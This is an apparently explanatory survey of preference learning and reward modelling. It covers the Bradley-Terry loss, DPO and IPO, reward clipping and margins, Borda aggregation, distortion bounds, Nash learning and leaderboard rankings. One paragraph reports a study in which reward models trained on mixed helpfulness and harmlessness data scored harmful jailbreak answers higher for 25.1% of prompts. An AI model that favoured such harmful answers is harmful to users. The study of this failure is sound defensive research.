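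*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) criticizes IPO for controlling the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not the probabilities themselves. Both could fall by a factor of 1,000 without changing h, and the lost probability would go to responses that nobody has compared. When there are too few comparisons to rule this out, many different chatbots minimize the loss, and some are far from the starting model. The objection applies equally to DPO, whose loss depends on the same ratio.

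IPO also rewards a response for being preferred over a particular set of other responses, so its result depends on where those responses come from. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyzes this dependence for both IPO and DPO. With unlimited data, DPO's result wouldn't depend on the choice of pairs if preferences followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.

### Keeping rewards within limits

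Developers who keep a separate reward model have several ways to stop its rewards from growing, and these methods differ in which probabilities the model can still produce.

A developer can centre the rewards by adding a small multiple of (s_c + s_r)² to the loss, which pulls the average reward of each pair toward zero. This term is zero when the rewards are d/2 and −d/2, however large the gap d is, so centring fixes the free constants but does not address one-sided labels.

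A ridge penalty adds (ρ/2)(s_c² + s_r²) and does limit the gap. So do softened labels, which treat each label as if it had a small probability ε of being wrong. The loss becomes

−(1 − ε) ln σ(d) − ε ln σ(−d),

and is smallest when σ(d) = 1 − ε. A third option is to force the output into a fixed interval. The table shows what happens to a pair with a single label, if training could adjust its two rewards freely.

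| Method | Final gap | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Centring only | no limit | approaches 1 |
| Ridge penalty, ρ = 0.1 | 2.13 | 0.894 |
| Softened labels, ε = 0.05 | 2.94 | 0.950 |
| Rewards from −2 to 2 | 4 | 0.982 |
| Rewards from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.731 |

Softened labels also distort the targets for pairs on which people disagree. If 80% of annotators prefer a response, softening with ε = 0.05 moves the target to 77%. But softened labels limit each compared pair separately, while a fixed interval limits the whole list, as in the earlier chain of three items.

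Developers can also clip rewards after training the reward model, by replacing any reward above some number c with c. Smaller rewards stay the same, but all responses that scored above c now get the same reward, so a chatbot that already reaches c on a prompt can't increase its reward there.

Margins have the opposite effect and widen the gaps. Meta's Llama 2 used the loss −ln σ(d − m), where m was larger if the annotator strongly preferred the chosen response. If the two responses had grades of 5 and 2, for instance, m could be 3. The margin uses the strength of the preference, which a plain win or loss doesn't record, but σ(d) is no longer the model's estimate of how often people would agree. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as the models grew. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) argues for margins that adapt to each pair, at least in role-play,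 where some chosen replies are far better than the alternative and others only slightly better.

Ties need separate treatment. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a reward model for generated video, found that the plain loss often produces sizeable reward gaps between videos that people had judged equal. Adding ties to the loss as a third outcome moved those gaps close to zero and kept large gaps for clear wins.

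### Does only the order matter?

Sun and colleagues ask whether reward models need the Bradley-Terry formula. In its support, they prove that a neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss eventually learns the true rewards up to a constant. The proof assumes that the true reward is a smooth function of the text's representation, that few pairs are extremely lopsided, and that training comes close to the lowest possible loss. They advise comparing responses that are fairly close in reward, because lopsided pairs reveal little about the size of a reward gap.

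The guaranteed bound on the error shrinks extremely slowly for representations of realistic size. Ignoring logarithms, it shrinks like n^(−k/(k + D)), where n is the number of comparisons, D is the number of entries in the representation and k measures how smooth and well balanced the problem is. With k = 4 and D = 2,000, halving the bound takes about 2⁵⁰¹ times as many comparisons. Reward models learn faster than that, so their success must depend on some simpler structure that the theorem doesn't use.

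"Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling" mainly argues that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, a property called order consistency. If a developer generates many responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, any increasing transformation of the true rewards would select the same response. Minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss also requires accurate probabilities, which may be a harder goal than necessary.

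An alternative is to train an ordinary classifier on individual responses instead of pairs. This method labels every chosen response 1 and every rejected response 0, trains the classifier to predict the label, and uses the predicted log-odds as the reward. It works with any standard classifier, including decision trees, which are hard to use with the paired loss.

They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models, two data sets about helpfulness and harmlessness, and between 5,000 and 40,000 comparisons. An existing reward model supplied the labels, with added noise that made 5% to 38% of them wrong. To test each new reward model, they generated 500 responses to a prompt, kept the one it scored highest, and checked that response's score under the existing reward model.

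The classifiers generally did better at every quantity of data, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Since the noise followed the logistic curve, the labels obeyed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so a wrong formula can't explain the cases where the Bradley-Terry models did worse. A plausible cause is that mislabeled pairs have a large influence on the paired loss.

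However, picking the best of 500 responses tests only their order, which is all that order consistency concerns. The classifier's rewards can have the right order but the wrong spacing. Suppose a response's opponents have true rewards of −3 and 3 equally often. Responses with true rewards of −3, 0, 3 and 6 would then get log-odds of −1.09, 0, 1.09 and 3.71, so equal steps of 3 would become steps of 1.09, 1.09 and 2.62.

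### Where the size of the reward matters

The spacing between rewards matters when a developer averages them. Suppose one version of a chatbot always receives a reward of 2, while another receives 0 and 3 equally often. The first has the higher average, 2 to 1.5. Changing the 3 to a 10 leaves the ranking of the responses unchanged but makes the second version look better, with an average of 5 to the first's 2.

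It also matters in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because the formula for π* contains e^(s/λ). The table gives three sets of rewards for three responses that the starting model gives equally often, with λ = 1. All three sets rank the responses in the same order.

| Rewards | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| 0, 1.9, 2 | 6.6% | 44.4% | 49.0% |
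| 0, 1, 5 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 97.6% |

The second set produces a chatbot that gives the second-best response nearly half the time, and the third produces one that almost always gives the same response. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ, so a developer can adjust λ to correct a wrong overall scale, but not to correct uneven spacing between the rewards.

Order consistency is therefore enough for choosing among finished responses but not for the standard way of training chatbots. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), which argues for training on ratings and comparisons together, shows that accurate rewards guarantee accurate probabilities. Accurate probabilities don't guarantee accurate rewards when preferences are nearly unanimous, because the logistic curve is almost flat near 0 and 1.

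*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of existing reward models, meaning how closely their predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. Calibration correlated strongly but not perfectly with accuracy at ranking pairs, so a developer who needs the probabilities has to test them separately.

### A robot that learned the wrong probabilities

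A high win rate in comparisons can also fail to measure what a developer wants to know. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated robot arm that pushes a small cube past an object it mustn't touch.

The researchers trained a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) to predict from a text description how often a push ends in each of 12 outcomes. Each outcome combines where the cube stops, whether it touched the object and whether it fell. The outcome depends on friction, delay and position errors that are not included in the description. The researchers simulated all 80 combinations of these for every push, which gave the exact frequency of each outcome. On new layouts, the model's estimate of the probability of a hazard, meaning a fall or a forbidden contact,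 was off by 2.4 percentage points on average.

They then continued its training with comparisons. For each comparison, the simulator drew an actual outcome, and a judge chose the candidate outcome, out of two, that was closer to it. The Bradley-Terry loss used the model's probability for each candidate as that candidate's weight. This training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that occurred in none of the 80 simulations of that push.

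A simpler case shows how this can happen. Suppose a ball stops on the left half the time and on the right half the time, never in the middle. When the candidates are "left" and "middle", the judge chooses "left" if the ball stopped on the left and "middle" if it stopped on the right, so each wins half the time. The other two pairs also split evenly, so the best-fitting weights are equal, and the model gives the middle a probability of 1/3.

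More data didn't reduce the misplaced probability, which was 33 points with 16 comparisons per push and about 38 to 43 points with 64 or more. Before training, the researchers had calculated that the loss would be lowest with an average of 37.9 points misplaced. The comparisons contained the right information, because training on them with a different loss that took the judge's rule into account misplaced no more than 1.4 points.

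The practical harm depended on the threshold and on which outcomes were included. The robot carried out a push only if the predicted probability of a hazard was below a threshold chosen before the new training. After that training, it wrongly rejected about 13% of pushes, up from 1.7%. Choosing a new threshold fixed this, but required the true frequencies, which the comparisons were supposed to replace. Four of the 12 outcomes were physically impossible, such as a cube that fell off the table and came to rest on it. With those four removed, about 29 points of probability were still misplaced, but decisions were worse by less than one percentage point on average.

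The study covers one simulated task, one small model and one kind of judge. Which outcomes count as having "never occurred" also depends on the 80 simulations, and a finer grid of 252 reduced the misplaced probability by about 13%. The result suggests caution about DPO, which also trains a language model's own probabilities on comparisons. Shi and colleagues' loss is the same as DPO's with λ = 1 and a starting model that treats all outcomes equally, though they didn't test DPO with an ordinary starting model. The result doesn't show that chatbot reward models are inaccurate, because nobody reads their scores as the frequencies of events.

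### Current practice

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls the plain Bradley-Terry loss the default for training reward models on pairs. The November 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook says that most preference tuning of language models uses Bradley-Terry models. Lambert adds that many well-known projects have modified the loss, but none of the changes has become the accepted best practice.

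The main alternatives to Bradley-Terry reward models do without either a single score for each response or comparisons between responses. Developers can ask a language model to choose the better of two responses, but Lambert reports that such judges tend to score lower than dedicated reward models on tests of reward modeling. For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, some developers train a network on individually labeled solutions to predict whether a solution is correct. A Bradley-Terry model can learn from the same solutions if developers pair correct ones with incorrect ones.

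Replacing the loss helped a lot in *Robometer* (2026), a reward model for robots. Its network takes two videos of a robot attempting a task and predicts which attempt is better, instead of scoring each video separately and comparing the scores. On unfamiliar data, this raised the correlation between its ranking of attempts and the correct ranking from 0.325 to 0.655. The researchers think the network learns more when it processes both videos together. Separate outputs estimate the robot's progress and whether it succeeded, so Robometer can still score videos individually and doesn't have to compare every pair.

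## One set of weights for people who disagree

A reward model gives each response one score, even when the people who compared the responses want different things. If each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with their own weights, the pooled choices generally don't follow it. The weights that best fit the pooled data can rank one response first even though people value another more on average.

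### Averaging several Bradley-Terry models

Suppose a population consists of several groups, each with its own scores. Fang and colleagues write the pooled probability as

p_ij = Σ_h q_h σ(s_i(h) − s_j(h)),

where q_h is the share of group h and s_i(h) is that group's score for item i.

Some pair of weights always fits the average preferences of a group choosing between two items, but with three items there may be no weights that fit. Suppose half of the people have weights of 81, 9 and 1 for A, B and C, and the other half are indifferent. Across the whole group, A beats B with probability (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.70, and B beats C equally often. The Bradley-Terry formula then requires A to beat C 84% of the time, but the true figure is (0.988 + 0.5) / 2, or 74%.

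The best-fitting weights are a compromise that depends on which pairs people compare. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, with unlimited data, the fit minimizes the average KL divergence between the true and fitted probabilities, with each pair counting in proportion to how often people compare it. In the example, if people compare each pair equally often, the fitted probabilities are 66% for A over B and for B over C, and 79% for A over C. If nobody compares A with C, they are 70%, 70% and 84%.

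Pukdee and colleagues also show that a developer can guarantee the formula holds exactly by drawing the winner of each pair from a "good" source of responses and the loser, independently, from a "bad" one. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the good source to its probability under the bad one. These scores describe how the two sources differ rather than what anyone prefers.

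### How strong preferences lose their strength

Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1. For 70% of users, response x is better than response y by 0.2, and for the other 30%, y is better by 0.8. On average, y is better by 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.10. If each user follows a Bradley-Terry model with sharpness β, a majority user chooses x with probability σ(0.2β) and a minority user chooses x with probability σ(−0.8β).

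| β | κ | Majority choosing x | Minority choosing x | All users choosing x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 55.0% | 31.0% | 47.8% |
| 4.25 | 70 | 70.1% | 3.2% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 88.1% | 0.03% | 61.7% |

At a sharpness of 10, x wins about 62% of comparisons even though y has the higher average utility. The minority already choose y almost every time, so the strength of their preference hardly affects the result. If y's utility for them were only 0.4 higher than x's, they would still choose y 98% of the time.

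At a sharpness of 1, y wins about 52% of comparisons. The logistic curve is nearly straight over this range, so a preference four times as strong moves the probability almost four times as far from 50%. Above a sharpness of about 4.25, y wins less than half of comparisons. The bound on the weights therefore determines how much the strength of people's preferences affects their choices. When κ is small, the overall win rate nearly follows average utility, and when κ is very large, it mostly depends on how many people prefer each option.

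With the narrow range, a developer needs more comparisons to establish a lead. At a sharpness of 1, y's lead would take about 2,000 comparisons to reach two standard errors, while x's lead at a sharpness of 10 would take about 70. A developer can't restore the lost intensity by putting a tighter bound on the fitted weights, because the 62% win rate is already in the data and any fit would put x first.

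### Why the fitted order follows Borda scores

With more than two items, the fitted model ranks them by Borda score, which is an item's average rate of winning against the others. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for data with "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who is judging. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a score for each item that can be fitted independently, and pairs drawn uniformly at random.

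The proof is short. With a small ridge penalty ρ to keep the scores finite, the best fit satisfies

Σ_j p_ij = Σ_j σ(s_i − s_j) + ρs_i

for every item i. Add 1/2 to both sides, as if each item also played itself. The right side is then the same increasing function of s_i for every item, so an item that wins more often must have a higher score.

Gölz and colleagues use a version of the theorem for unequal sampling. If the two items in each pair are drawn independently, the best-fitting order ranks items by their win rate against a randomly drawn opponent. This no longer holds if particular pairings are favored. The choice of draws mattered in a robot experiment by Shi and colleagues, who drew candidate outcomes mostly from the model's own predictions. The best-fitting order differed from the plain Borda order in 107 of 153 situations.

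Borda scores can differ sharply from average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. The high-income users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, American federal aid for low-income students. If the information lowers utility by 1 for each of the 80% of users who don't need it and raises it by 50 for each of the other 20%, including it raises average utility by 9.2. But responses that include it win only 20% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

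The two orders can differ because, if people always choose what they prefer, an item's Borda score is its average percentile in people's rankings. A percentile measures what share of the list a person likes less than the item, but not how much less. The orders agree if people's deviations from the average utility are independent and have the same distribution for every item. The grant example violates this condition because opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about other advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, however many there are.

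Hidden context can also come from the instructions given to raters. In one of Anthropic's public data sets, raters judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer. A model trained on the harmlessness data alone scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of the prompts, but one trained on both kinds of data did for 25.1%. They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each response and judged responses by the bottom of that range. This reduced the figure to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

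### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by a method's distortion, which is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the method's choice, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that the method may deliver as little as half of the highest achievable average utility.

As before, users have personal utilities between 0 and 1 and share the same sharpness β. The number of users is unlimited, so the loss comes from the kind of data rather than a shortage of it. The method receives only the comparison results and picks an item or a random mix of items.

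If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues construct a population whose answers reveal nothing. Take β = 4.60, so that a user picks the worst item over the best 1% of the time. A minority of 2.3% have a utility of 1 for item a and 0 for everything else. The other users have a utility of 0 for a and 0.01 for everything else. With these numbers, every pair splits 50–50. The average utility is 0.0229 for a and 0.0098 for any other item, which is 2.34 times lower. But the data look the same whichever item is the special one, so on a long list a method will almost certainly miss it.

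The ratio makes this loss look larger than it is, because the difference is only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratio also depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. If every utility were 0.5 higher, people would make the same choices, but the ratio would be 1.03.

Standard reward-based training does worse than this minimum. Without a limit on how far the chatbot can move from its starting model, it puts all its probability on the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is then at most the square of the minimum, and for large β at least about β. Their formulas give these values:

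| β | Minimum for any method | Borda winner, at least | Borda winner, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 4.60 | 2.34 | 3.15 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

### When the chatbot must stay near its starting model

Developers normally limit how far training can move a chatbot, and this limit can make the distortion of standard training grow exponentially with β. The results also apply to direct preference optimization, which is equivalent to standard training in this setting.

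An example with three responses shows why. Let β = 4.60. For 96% of users, the utilities of a, b and c are 0.2, 0 and 1, and for the other 4%, they are 0, 1 and 0. The average utility is 0.192 for a and 0.04 for b, and a beats b in 69% of comparisons. But b beats c 4.9% of the time, while a beats c 4.4% of the time. This is because b's few supporters almost always choose it over c, while a's many supporters like c far more than a. If c appears in the data 100 times as often as a or b, the comparisons with c dominate the fit, and b gets a higher reward than a.

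This does harm only when the chatbot can't give c, the best of the three responses. If the starting model almost never gives c, and the limit keeps the trained chatbot from giving it much more often, the chatbot has to choose between a and b. It chooses b, which has about a fifth of a's average utility. In the population that Gölz and colleagues use in their proof, the ratio is about 220 at a sharpness of 10. If the data favor particular pairings, no value of β limits the distortion.

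These results depend on c being common in the data but rare in the starting model's answers. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the compared responses come from the starting model. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues focus on this mismatch and analyze training with clipped rewards. They call standard training "a decent utilitarian aligner" in their subtitle.

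### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback replaces the single score with a game. Each of two players chooses a mix of responses and tries to have its response preferred to the other's. The solution is a mix that no alternative beats more than half the time on average. For rock, paper and scissors, it gives each a probability of 1/3.

The distortion of Nash learning equals the minimum in the table, with or without a limit on distance from the starting model, and however the analyst draws the pairs. The proof uses the earlier straight-line bounds on the logistic curve. They imply that if one item wins at least half its comparisons with another, its average utility is at least 4ℓ times the other's. The bounds are linear, so the same holds for mixes of items. The Nash mix wins at least half the time against the best allowed mix, so its distortion is at most 1/(4ℓ), which is the minimum.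 A limit on distance doesn't affect the argument, because both players face the same limit. In the example with three responses, Nash learning would mostly give a, because a beats b directly.

Nash learning doesn't change the outcome in the two-group example. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties or a penalty for leaving the starting model, it mixes responses only when no response beats every other by a majority. At a sharpness of 10, x beats y, so Nash learning would always give x, just as standard training would. Its guarantee covers the worst case and doesn't make it better than standard training for every population.

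### Recovering the separate groups

Averaging each group's utilities would solve the problem, but an analyst can't always recover them from the pooled data. With two groups and three items, there are five unknowns (two score gaps for each group and the split between the groups) but only three win rates, so many different populations fit equally well. Recovery is more plausible with longer lists. With two groups, ten items give 45 win rates for 19 unknowns.

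Fang and colleagues call such mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze" and cite a series of papers on when the data identify them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that pairwise comparisons can't identify the distribution of preferences among different kinds of annotators, and that identifying it requires rankings of at least three responses. Ranking more responses doesn't always help, even with only two groups, as the population in which every pair splits 50–50 shows.

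### Asking each person more than once

If x and y split the votes evenly, all users may be indifferent, or half may choose x 99% of the time and the other half y 99% of the time. One answer per user can't distinguish these cases, but asking each user the same question twice can. Indifferent users would repeat their choice 50% of the time, while users with strong preferences would repeat theirs 98% of the time.

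Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, prove that a number of repetitions proportional to ln(1/Δ) for each user and task is enough to rank items by average utility, where Δ is the smallest gap between two averages. The obvious method estimates each user's utility gap within its known limits and averages the results. It needs at least a constant times 1/Δ² repetitions because the limits bias the extreme estimates.

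One of their better methods takes the W times that a user chose x in d comparisons and estimates the gap as

(H_W − H_(d−W)) / β, where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H_0 = 0.

It works because the log-odds can be written as an infinite series,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = Σ_k (p^k − (1 − p)^k) / k,

and the average of H_W − H_(d−W) is exactly the first d terms. If utilities are bounded, p stays away from 0 and 1, and the missing terms shrink exponentially as d grows. No method can improve on the logarithm, because d answers reveal only the population averages of p, p² and so on up to p^d. Two populations can share all of these and still have average utility gaps of opposite signs.

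The logarithm leaves out a constant that grows quickly with the sharpness. In the two-group example with β = 10, this estimator would still favor x on average until each user had compared the same pair about 60 times. Another of Aiyer and Shao's methods draws the number of repetitions at random. In one simulation, it averaged only 1 to 2.24 repetitions per user and task, though it occasionally used many more.

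Repeated answers must also be independent. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it, which would make a weak preference look strong. Existing data also rarely contain enough repetition. Aiyer and Shao note that an early Chatbot Arena data set had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

### Using what is known about users

If the hidden context is a user's income, recording it would let the admissions chatbot mention the grant to the students who need it. Gölz and colleagues list several methods that go further by inferring users' tastes from their choices. Some learn a separate reward model for each cluster of users and then train a chatbot to do as well as possible for the worst-off cluster. Others personalize the chatbot, so they don't need a single ranking for everyone. Recorded features such as income help only as far as they explain the disagreement.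 Fang and colleagues say much of the statistical theory for models with user effects is still open.

Even if we could separate the groups perfectly, we wouldn't know whose preferences are stronger. In the two-group example, the minority would give the same answers if y were better for them by 0.2 and they judged with a sharpness of 40 instead of 10. Average utility would then favor x by 0.08. Gölz and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that everyone has the same sharpness, as do Aiyer and Shao, but comparisons can't confirm that assumption.

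### Accepting Borda as a fair rule

Since comparisons can't reliably measure how strongly people prefer one response to another, a developer might decide to count every choice equally and treat the Borda order as the goal. One reason to do so, given by Siththaranjan and colleagues, is that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". Borda also tends to favor compromises. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, and that everyone always chooses according to their ranking. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda score is 0.6. Nobody ranks B last, and it wins with a score of 0.7 because it loses narrowly to A but always beats C.

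The same example shows two weaknesses. Removing C, which nobody ranks first, would make A the winner. And if A's supporters falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's score would fall to 0.4 and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

### What a leaderboard averages

A public leaderboard such as Arena's also fits one set of weights to votes from people with different tastes and tasks. If pairs are sampled evenly, it ranks AI systems by how often they beat the others, not by how useful they are on average. A system that is slightly better for most prompts can therefore outrank one that is far better for a few. Gölz and colleagues conclude that, in the worst case, the top system could be about β times less useful than another on the list, or even less useful if the leaderboard favors certain pairings. Arena reweights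 votes to address uneven pairings, but the votes still don't record how much better one answer is. These worst cases don't show that the current order is wrong. Aiyer and Shao describe two alternatives. One is to publish separate leaderboards for different kinds of prompt. The other, in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026), uses ideas from voting theory to produce a ranking that remains stable when users disagree.
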